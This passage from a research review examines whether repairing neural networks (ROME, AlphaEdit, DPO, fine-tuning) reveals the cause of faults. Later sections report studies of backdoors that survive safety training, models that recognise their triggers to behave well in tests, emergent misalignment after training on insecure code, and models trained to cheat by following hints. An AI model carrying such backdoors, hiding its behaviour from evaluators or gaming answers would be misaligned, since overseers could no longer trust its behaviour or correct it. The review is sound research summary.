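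Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer doing worse, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer. That left little variation in the other layers for tracing to explain. Results on reworded prompts varied much more within each layer, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variance that the layer explained. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing and editing success when they used MEMIT, fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL or a second dataset, or when they looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

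They then asked whether writing in a false answer was simply the wrong task for tracing to predict, and designed four others. Take a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the explained variance with any of four editing methods:

| Task | Goal of the edit | Most added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
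| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when noise hid the name | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing is the editing task most like causal tracing, because the goal of both is to restore the right answer after noise has hidden the subject. On this task, fine-tuning worked somewhat better in layers with large tracing effects. The relationship was statistically significant but small, and always editing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to name the right country for a university it can't identify. The result for Fact Erasure matters more, because it seems that knowing a fact's location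 should help most when removing it.

### How ROME can work in the wrong layer

The hidden state is a running total, so a large addition in one layer can outweigh what other layers add. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 units in favour of "Seattle", and ROME changes layer 6 to add 10 units in favour of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", even though layers 16 to 20 still store the old fact and layer 6 never did.

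The way ROME chooses v\* makes this kind of override likely. Gradient descent adjusts v\* until the whole model, including its later layers, gives the new answer, so it can compensate for whatever the other layers contribute. Causal tracing is meant to find where training stored a fact, but a ROME edit can work at any layer where changing the value can produce the new answer. A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

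Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, citing evidence that a model's layers can be swapped with little harm. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great harm, and they regard their own explanation as unproven.

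The earlier evidence seemed to support tracing because it compared averages. On average, edits work best in roughly the layers where the average tracing effect is largest. That can be true even if tracing gives no information about which layer is best to edit for a particular fact. Tracing did correctly identify the last token of the subject's name as the best position for ROME to edit, although nobody had checked this for individual facts either.

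### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that another kind of localisation helps. Causal tracing scores each part of a network by its effect on the final answer. Earlier research had divided factual recall into stages, in which early MLPs look up the fact and add it to the hidden state, and later components extract it and put it in the form the question requires. A method that measures only effects on the output may favour the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the fact in the hidden state, so the model might still produce it in answer to a differently worded question.

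To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained a *probe* after each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the athlete's sport from the hidden state. They inferred that the lookup happens in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so for its facts they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLPs that influence it most through those components.

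They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of each model, using a loss with terms for the new answers, the facts to be kept and ordinary text. The lookup set contained as many weights as the sets chosen by causal tracing or at random. They also trained all the MLPs and, separately, the whole network.

The choice of which weights to edit made little difference on the prompt used for training, but it mattered on harder tests. Guo and colleagues reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport and then asked the edited models about them in multiple-choice form. Models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than any alternative. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the places chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with only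 about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Using probes, the researchers could still decode the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing.

In another experiment, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player and replace it with nothing in particular:

| Weights trained | Basketball players, usual prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge test |
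|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The first two columns should be low and the last two high. Causal tracing did very badly, but training the whole network came fairly close to training the lookup layers. A model could also get a perfect score on this task just by learning never to answer "basketball", because all the remaining athletes play something else.

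The relearning test supports localisation less than the gap between 63% and 20% suggests, because training the whole network, all the MLPs or a random selection made the facts nearly as hard to relearn as training the lookup layers did. On CounterFact, the model relearned no more than 7% of the facts after any method, so the test could barely distinguish between the methods. The multiple-choice results for reassigned athletes are better evidence for editing the lookup, because it clearly beat every alternative there.

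### Two kinds of success

Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit made the new answer likely, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer returned when someone rephrased the question or retrained the model. An edit can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as when a large addition at layer 6 overrides a fact that remains in later layers. The two sets of results are compatible, since Guo and colleagues also found, using the simpler first measure, that the choice of weights hardly mattered, and they confirmed that tracing by output doesn't help.

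Hase and colleagues compared layers for each fact separately, while Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts. Neither group tested whether a layer's part in looking up a particular fact predicts how durable an edit of that fact will be. The lookup layers are also early, close to where Hase and colleagues would edit regardless of tracing. Guo and colleagues compared them with randomly chosen MLPs, but a comparison with other early MLPs would show more clearly how much the probes contributed.

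The choice between these measures depends on the purpose of the repair. If a company wants its model to name the new chief executive, the old name can stay somewhere in the network as long as the model doesn't output it. For removing dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download and retrain, durability matters most, and the evidence for localising the lookup is more relevant than the evidence against causal tracing.

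### Many edits in a row

Most of these tests applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls this *single editing* and describes it as far from real use. In *sequential editing*, each edit starts from the model produced by the previous edit, so the damage can build up.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT slowly lost earlier edits and other facts, then collapsed. MEMIT lasted longer than ROME and was less likely to collapse after a single bad edit, but its specificity also declined steadily.

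*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by restricting each change to directions that the old keys don't use, called their *null space*. In the two-by-two example, suppose that (2, 0) is the only old key. Its second entry is zero, so changing the second column of W doesn't affect its output. The change [0 0; 0 2] makes k\* return (1, 3), and (2, 0) still returns (2, 0).

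For a real model, AlphaEdit computes a matrix P that removes everything outside the null space of the old keys, K₀, and replaces the weight change Δ with ΔP. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer returns the same values for the old keys as before. A further term protects earlier edits. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Real keys have some component in almost every direction, so the method counts directions where that component is very small as part of the null space. The old values are therefore only approximately preserved.

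AlphaEdit and MEMIT were each used to make 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, 100 at a time. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT, and the model's scores on general language tasks stayed roughly steady through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. Specificity still fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, and to 51.6% with MEMIT. Similar subjects tend to have similar keys, and AlphaEdit probably doesn't protect all of them.

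The protection also has a limit. In the example there was only one free direction, and the first edit used it. A second edit would have to disturb either the old key or the first edit. Large models have thousands of directions, but the number is finite. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, confirmed the original efficacy scores and then kept going to 10,000 edits:

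| Efficacy after | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, efficacy was near 50%, which means that the models preferred the old answer about as often as the new one. If they had only lost the edits, efficacy would have gone back towards its value in the first column. Specificity was also near 50%, so the models seem to have lost the ability to tell the answers apart. That makes GPT-J's recovery after 5,000 more edits hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an error in the evaluation. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL showed no sudden collapse on general language tasks, but Llama 3 8B declined more clearly. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions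 fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. It reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which changes the value that AlphaEdit wrote. Efficacy on Phi-3 was 48.9%, but this is weak evidence about editing because the test barely distinguished true answers from false ones in the unedited model (46.4%).

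A newer method, *EvoEdit* (2025), updates the protected directions as edits accumulate. After 2,000 edits, it had the best or second-best score on nearly every measure. The paper also tests up to 10,000 edits on Llama 3.

### Editing under realistic conditions

Suresh and Hariharan found another problem that the usual scores don't show. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when efficacy was above 99%. Correcting a fault in the published text-generation code fixed only the unedited models, and they couldn't establish whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or from the edits. Efficacy can miss such damage because it compares the probabilities of two given answers and doesn't involve any text written by the model.

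Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual tests overstate success. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and used six editing methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers. When the edited model answered in the normal way, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier papers.

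Two testing practices caused most of the difference. One is *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. If the model starts with the wrong first name for Grete Stern's husband, it is still given "Horacio" and gets credit for predicting "Coppola". The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any false text that follows. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) raises similar doubts about how researchers measure the effect on unrelated facts.

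The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. On CounterFact, average success fell from 96.5% with the usual test to 55.7% with realistic answering. The drops varied widely. ROME on Llama 3 fell from 99.9% to 87.7%. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added component, fell from 100% to 0.8%, largely because the models went on to write something false after the right answer. ROME and plain fine-tuning were among the most reliable methods, and each beat the other on some models.

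Sequential editing did far worse, averaging about 10% success under realistic conditions after only 1,000 edits. This makes the result from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* look more important, since fine-tuning that kept returning to earlier corrections could handle 100,000 of them. However, that approach needs all the corrections at once, so a company that receives them one at a time would have to keep them and train on them again.

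### What an edit teaches the model

Even a correct answer may not mean that an edited model has learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English (it was French). When they then gave the models the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the models still answered "English". This happened with all nine editing methods they tested, on all four datasets. The models even tended to answer "English" after an edit based on the statement that her mother language is *not* English. When Liu and colleagues asked the models whether the new statement was true or false, every method did much worse than on the usual test.

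Liu and colleagues think that editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new answer. The design of ROME and its successors makes this plausible. These methods write the new value at the last token of the name, and information in these models never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The edited layer therefore adds the same value at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" comes later. Only the later layers can take account of the "not", and the edit doesn't train them to do so.

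An unedited model might also answer "French" to the negated prompt, so some of this failure may come from the models' general trouble with negation. The true-or-false questions avoid that difficulty. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls the broader problem "surface compliance" and tests AlphaEdit and two other recent methods for it under sequential editing.

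## Why a successful repair does not explain the fault

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from giving that label to any picture. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" found nothing, although searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. By 2023 searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" failed too, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm.

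The first test of a fix like this is whether it has stopped the behaviour, and this one has, at least for that label. The block would make a poor repair, because it caused a regression for every gorilla that had been labelled correctly. But Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported it "at least for a while", since people seldom need to find a gorilla in their photos and the insult does real harm.

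Whether anyone knows the cause is a separate question. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training pictures had included too few Black people. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company could test it, for example by retraining the network with more pictures of Black people and counting the errors. It also explains only what was wrong with the data, not what went wrong inside the network.

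Finally, blocking the label "gorilla" did not show that Google had removed the cause of the error. Google said that it had made its image collections more diverse, but it never let users judge the result. Google Lens, a later product, did not name a gorilla in a photograph but offered pictures of other gorillas as visual matches, so the system could evidently still recognise the animal. Similar errors also appeared where the block did not apply. During internal tests years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch revealed that one of Google's image-labelling services had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun".

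Retraining a network on better pictures might remove a fault without anyone learning what the fault was, and a researcher might find the cause of a fault but be unable to fix it.

### When understanding is only a means

In a parable from interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally, two people try to fix the gorilla error. Alice looks for the mechanism inside the network, while Bob uses simpler tools. Alice's solution would make a more interesting paper, but it is harder to carry out and may be more likely to fail. The moral is that engineers should judge methods by whether they solve the problem, and give no extra credit for insight into the mechanism.

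Maya Krishnan makes a philosophical version of this argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that when people complain of a "black box problem" in machine learning because nobody can follow how a network reaches its answers, they usually want something else, such as fewer errors or fairer decisions. Understanding the network is one possible way to get it. In her view, people who treat understanding as the goal mistake one solution for the problem, which discourages them from looking for others.

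The argument is strongest when engineers can test directly whether the real goal has been met. If the goal is that the app never calls a person a gorilla, they can test it on many photographs of people. The argument is weaker when the failing inputs are unknown, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. The parable comes with a similar concession, that looking inside a network may be especially useful for catching a system that hides what it will do. Neither argument rules out that a diagnosis can sometimes lead to a better repair. But if a repair doesn't need an explanation, its success doesn't prove that anyone has one.

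### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, measured how much a successful edit reveals about where a behaviour comes from. They worked with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In each of its 32 layers, attention consists of 32 *heads* that work side by side, which makes 1,024 heads in total. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, had made the model more truthful by changing just 16 of them. It works as follows:

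1. Run the model on questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, each followed by a true or a false answer, and record the activations of every head.
2. For each head, train a probe to tell true answers from false ones, and select the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each selected head, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. Add a multiple of this difference to the head's activations whenever the model writes.

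Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers by multiplying their truthfulness by their informativeness, since a model could avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. They compared edits to the 16 selected heads with edits to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Truthfulness therefore seemed to be located in the selected heads.

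However, the second and third steps use the same activations. If a probe can't separate true answers from false ones in a head, the difference between the two averages there is mostly noise, so the edit will be weak. The random heads may have failed because they received bad edits, even if they were good places to edit.

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each place. They trained the edit on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit has the form

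new hidden state = old hidden state + (a · o) × (W₁b₁ + W₂b₂ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

where o holds the activations of all 32 heads and W₁ is the matrix that carries the first head's activations into the hidden state. Training chooses a and the b's. Each b is a direction in which to push one head, and a · o sets how hard to push for a given input. Setting b to zero for every other head confines the push to the chosen ones.

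With all 1,024 heads available, this training gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, which Wang and Veitch took as the best achievable result. Optimal edits at the 16 selected heads were about as good, but so, often, were optimal edits at 16 random heads, using the same random sets that had seemed useless before. Without that comparison, the result at the selected heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

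Editing 16 heads at once might give enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of the 24 matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, though with only 24 heads sampled, this estimate is very rough.

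Each single-head edit pushes only one head, but the strength of the push, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer, so the edits are not quite as local as they sound. Location also mattered somewhat, because 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full result. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. The probes may therefore have found something about how the model represents truth, but they did not find the place that controls whether it writes true answers.

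Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show the inference is unreliable. Hase and colleagues had earlier found something similar when editing facts, as tracing hardly helped predict which layer was best to edit.

### From "this change fixes it" to "this part caused it"

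The faulty inference has one step:

1. Changing part A of the network stops the behaviour.
2. Therefore part A caused the behaviour.

The first statement can be true of many parts at once, including parts that work exactly as they should. An example with a known cause makes this clear. Suppose that the activation h₂ in the car's classifier should be high only when somebody is sitting on a bicycle, but a bad weight in an earlier layer makes it high whenever a person is near one. For the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, h₂ should be 0.3 and is 0.8, so the pedestrian score of 2 loses to the rider score of 2.2. Any of these changes corrects the label:

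| Change | Pedestrian score | Rider score | Removes the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight from h₂ to "rider" from 1.5 to 1.2 | 2 | 1.96 | no |
| Lower the weight from h₁ to "rider" from 1 to 0.7 | 2 | 1.9 | no |
| Raise the weight from h₁ to "pedestrian" from 2 to 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | no |
| Add a constant of 0.3 to the pedestrian score | 2.3 | 2.2 | no |
| Correct the earlier weight, so that h₂ is 0.3 | 2 | 1.45 | yes |

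The first four changes compensate for the error by altering something that was not broken, so an engineer who tried only the first would have a fix that works for this picture but the wrong explanation of the fault.

The engineer needs evidence beyond the fix to test the theory. If the earlier weight caused the mistakes, h₂ should also be too high for a pedestrian standing beside a parked bicycle, and it should drop when the engineer erases the bicycle from the picture. Putting the same bad weight into a working copy of the network should produce the same mistakes. The engineer could also test equally large changes elsewhere, like those to random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment, to see whether the suspected part matters more than other parts.

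If changing a part of the network doesn't stop the behaviour, that part may still have contributed to it, because other parts may do the same job.

### Neurons that solve a failure

Some repair researchers build this distinction into their methods. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) presents MINT, a method for repairing language models that write computer code. MINT distinguishes the neurons that cause a failure from those that can correct it, and patches the second kind. Gu and colleagues contrast this with ordinary debugging, where the line that causes a failure is also the line to fix.

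A failure here means that the model's most probable next token is not the right one. MINT first gives each neuron an attribution score, calculated from its activation and gradient, which estimates how much it contributes to the wrong token. It then works out a patch. For every token in the vocabulary, MINT computes a point in the space of hidden states that stands for that token. The patch moves a neuron's weights r in the direction s that leads from the wrong token's point to the right one's:

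new weights = (r + αs) / (1 + α)

With α = 1, the new weights are halfway between r and s. For each neuron, MINT looks for the smallest α that makes the right token as probable as possible.

Finally, MINT simulates the patches to measure each neuron's *patching gain*, or how much patching that neuron would help. It then patches one neuron at a time, checking the model's answer after each, until the right token ranks first. If that hasn't happened after a fixed number of neurons, MINT restores the old weights. Patching one or two neurons is usually enough. On three coding tasks, Gu and colleagues report exact-match scores 5.7% to 20.8% better than the best earlier method for one model, and 3.9% to 18.5% better for another.

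MINT measures directly how useful it is to patch a neuron, which is a sensible response to the problem with suspicion scores, since a neuron can have a high attribution score even when patching it is no use. But the method establishes only which neurons can be patched to fix a failure. It treats neurons with high attribution scores as causes, although contributing to a wrong answer is weaker than causing it. Gu and colleagues also call the neurons with the highest gain "buggy neurons", which again blurs the distinction between where a fault can be repaired and what caused it, since a neuron can be a convenient place for a patch without being faulty.

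### Toxic components after preference training

A repair can also leave the machinery behind a behaviour in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from before the chatbot era. Each neuron in the model's MLPs has input weights, which determine how strongly it turns on, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic text and looked for neurons whose output weights pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

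They then repaired the model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless, and raises the probability of the harmless one relative to the toxic one. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The repaired model still contained the toxic neurons, and none of its weights had changed much. Small shifts across many earlier neurons had added up to an offset in the hidden state, which made the toxic neurons activate less. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons in the repaired model by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the repair, with no loss of fluency.

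This experiment shows that the ability to write toxic text had survived. It seemed to show how training had suppressed it too. If turning up a few neurons brings toxicity back, then turning them down was presumably what had removed it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in four models, with Lee as a co-author. They ran each original model with the 256 most toxic neurons set to the activations they had after preference training, and left everything else alone:

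| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After preference training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, with 256 toxic neurons turned down | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, with four larger groups of neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Turning down the toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement. The rest came from slight shifts in all the MLP neurons. A little over half of them moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, for a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, including some that became more active and whose output weights pointed away from toxic language. Changing all four groups in the original models had an effect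 close to that of preference training. The match wasn't exact because the change left out the neurons that had shifted the other way. It reduced toxicity more than preference training did in two of the models and less in the other two.

The 2024 finding that the toxic components remain still holds, but the accompanying explanation of how training bypassed them left out most of the mechanism. Seven neurons were enough to undo the repair, but neurons like them explained only a small part of how the repair worked.

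Training can mask desirable behaviour in the same way. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examines models that became less safe after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Removing neurons associated with reasoning made them safer again, while removing random neurons had no effect. The paper concludes that the safety mechanism was still present but masked by the reasoning mechanism. The random control makes this more convincing, but removing reasoning neurons might also raise safety scores by making the model less able to write a harmful answer.

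### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. In some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then behaved well in more of the tests but were still dangerous when the real trigger appeared.

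If no input used in retraining contains the trigger, the loss does not depend on what the model does when the trigger appears, so any effect of retraining on the backdoor is accidental.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines what happens to a backdoor when developers keep fine-tuning a model that uses software tools. It cites evidence that backdoors can survive further training on trustworthy data, whether an attacker planted them through training examples or by editing weights. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive by choosing poisoned examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of ordinary tasks, so that later training on those tasks tends to preserve the backdoor.

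*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) observes that no existing defence has removed backdoors consistently across models and types of attack. It proposes to find a direction in the model's activations that is linked to the backdoor and edit the weights so that they can no longer write in that direction. For a direction d of length 1 and a weight matrix W, the standard calculation is

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

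If d is (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The method targets the mechanism instead of the behaviour, but it depends on finding the right direction. Such directions can also overlap with those that a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the method has to preserve these refusals.

### Whether a relapse shows that the cause survived

If the cause of a fault is still in the network, further training might bring the fault back. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this as a test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that an expert had chosen option E. Among questions the model answered correctly without a hint, adding one changed 70.3% of its answers to the hinted option, up from 26.1%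 before this training.

Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of honest answers reduced this rate to 5.9%, well below the model's starting rate. After training on 2,000 examples of cheating, the rate rose to 35.5%. It also rose to 11.1% after training on 6,000 reasoning problems unrelated to hints.

He and colleagues also tried a new method, PEARL. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them can continue as it did before the training. PEARL cuts off the faulty model's bad answers at random points, has the model continue from there, and uses reinforcement learning to reward continuations that reach the right answer. The cheating rate fell to 2.0%, then rose to 21.8% after the cheating examples and to 4.1% after the unrelated ones. On a smaller model, however, plain supervised fine-tuning lasted better when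 there were many cheating examples.

These relapses are weaker evidence than they appear that the cause survived the repair. Training on 2,000 examples had taken the original model from 26.1% to 70.3%. A repaired model that reaches 35.5% after another 2,000 may simply be learning to cheat again, more slowly than the original did.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) includes the control needed to check whether a repair is superficial. It applied several repairs for a similar fault and then fine-tuned each repaired model on harmless instructions. The fault became more common in all of them, but also in the original, unrepaired model. The repairs to the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their benefit, which would have looked like proof that they were superficial if there had been no unrepaired model for comparison. After subtracting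 the unrepaired model's increase, the relapse in every Gemma model was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. The results for Llama were less clear.

Another way to deal with the cause of a fault is to prevent the mechanism behind it from forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability and safety, describes research suggesting that safety fine-tuning often leaves abilities in the model and acts as a "wrapper" around them. It contrasts this with filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. Language models with 6.9 billion weights that had trained on filtered data stayed resistant after 10,000 steps of training on texts about biological threats. Filtering requires developers to know in advance what to leave out and to train a new model, so it can't repair an existing one.

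### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Researchers at OpenAI both repaired it and looked for its cause, so the repair and the explanation can be compared in one model.

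A misaligned model can be repaired with little training and no knowledge of what happened inside it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

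The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the harmful training more fully, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its spread to other topics. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had also not returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

Finding the cause took a separate and much longer investigation. Wang and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They used it to compare the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning:

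1. They measured each feature's average activation on the same test prompts in both models, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They *steered* the original model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and kept those that caused the most misalignment while the text stayed coherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether they improved.
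4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features passed. The most powerful one was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a villain, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining texts. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the malicious characters because they make such code more likely, but these characters also give malicious answers on other subjects.

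Steering alone would not establish this, for the same reason that Wang and Veitch's edits did not locate truthfulness, but here there is also other evidence. The harmful training had made these features more active, and the toxic persona feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across all kinds of training data. That feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the behavioural tests did not yet detect any misalignment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it readily and were comparing two models separated by a short period of training.

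Later work supports the explanation but does not settle it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses a weakness in the original method, which found the features in models that were already misaligned. Such features might reflect the misalignment instead of causing it. The paper identifies the relevant directions before any harmful training and compares them with random sets of the same size.

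*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival theory, that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart instead of just strengthening the bad ones. To decide between the two theories, the paper proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep its characters distinct, and seeing whether the misalignment still appears. Researchers were still designing experiments to establish the cause almost a year after the repair had worked in 35 steps.

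A model could also pass the standard tests and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as code, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

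The later training had therefore removed most of the problem, even for these prompts. Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training hid far more of the problem. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those with the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

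He and colleagues tested how long such repairs last, using GPT-OSS-20B. After the model was trained on insecure code, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples reduced this to 3.83%, but it rose to 14.82% after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. PEARL reduced it to 1.02%, and it stayed below 2% throughout the further training. PEARL requires only bad answers from the faulty model and a way to score the continuations, so it does not depend on persona features or any other theory about the cause.

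## When a diagnosis helps to repair

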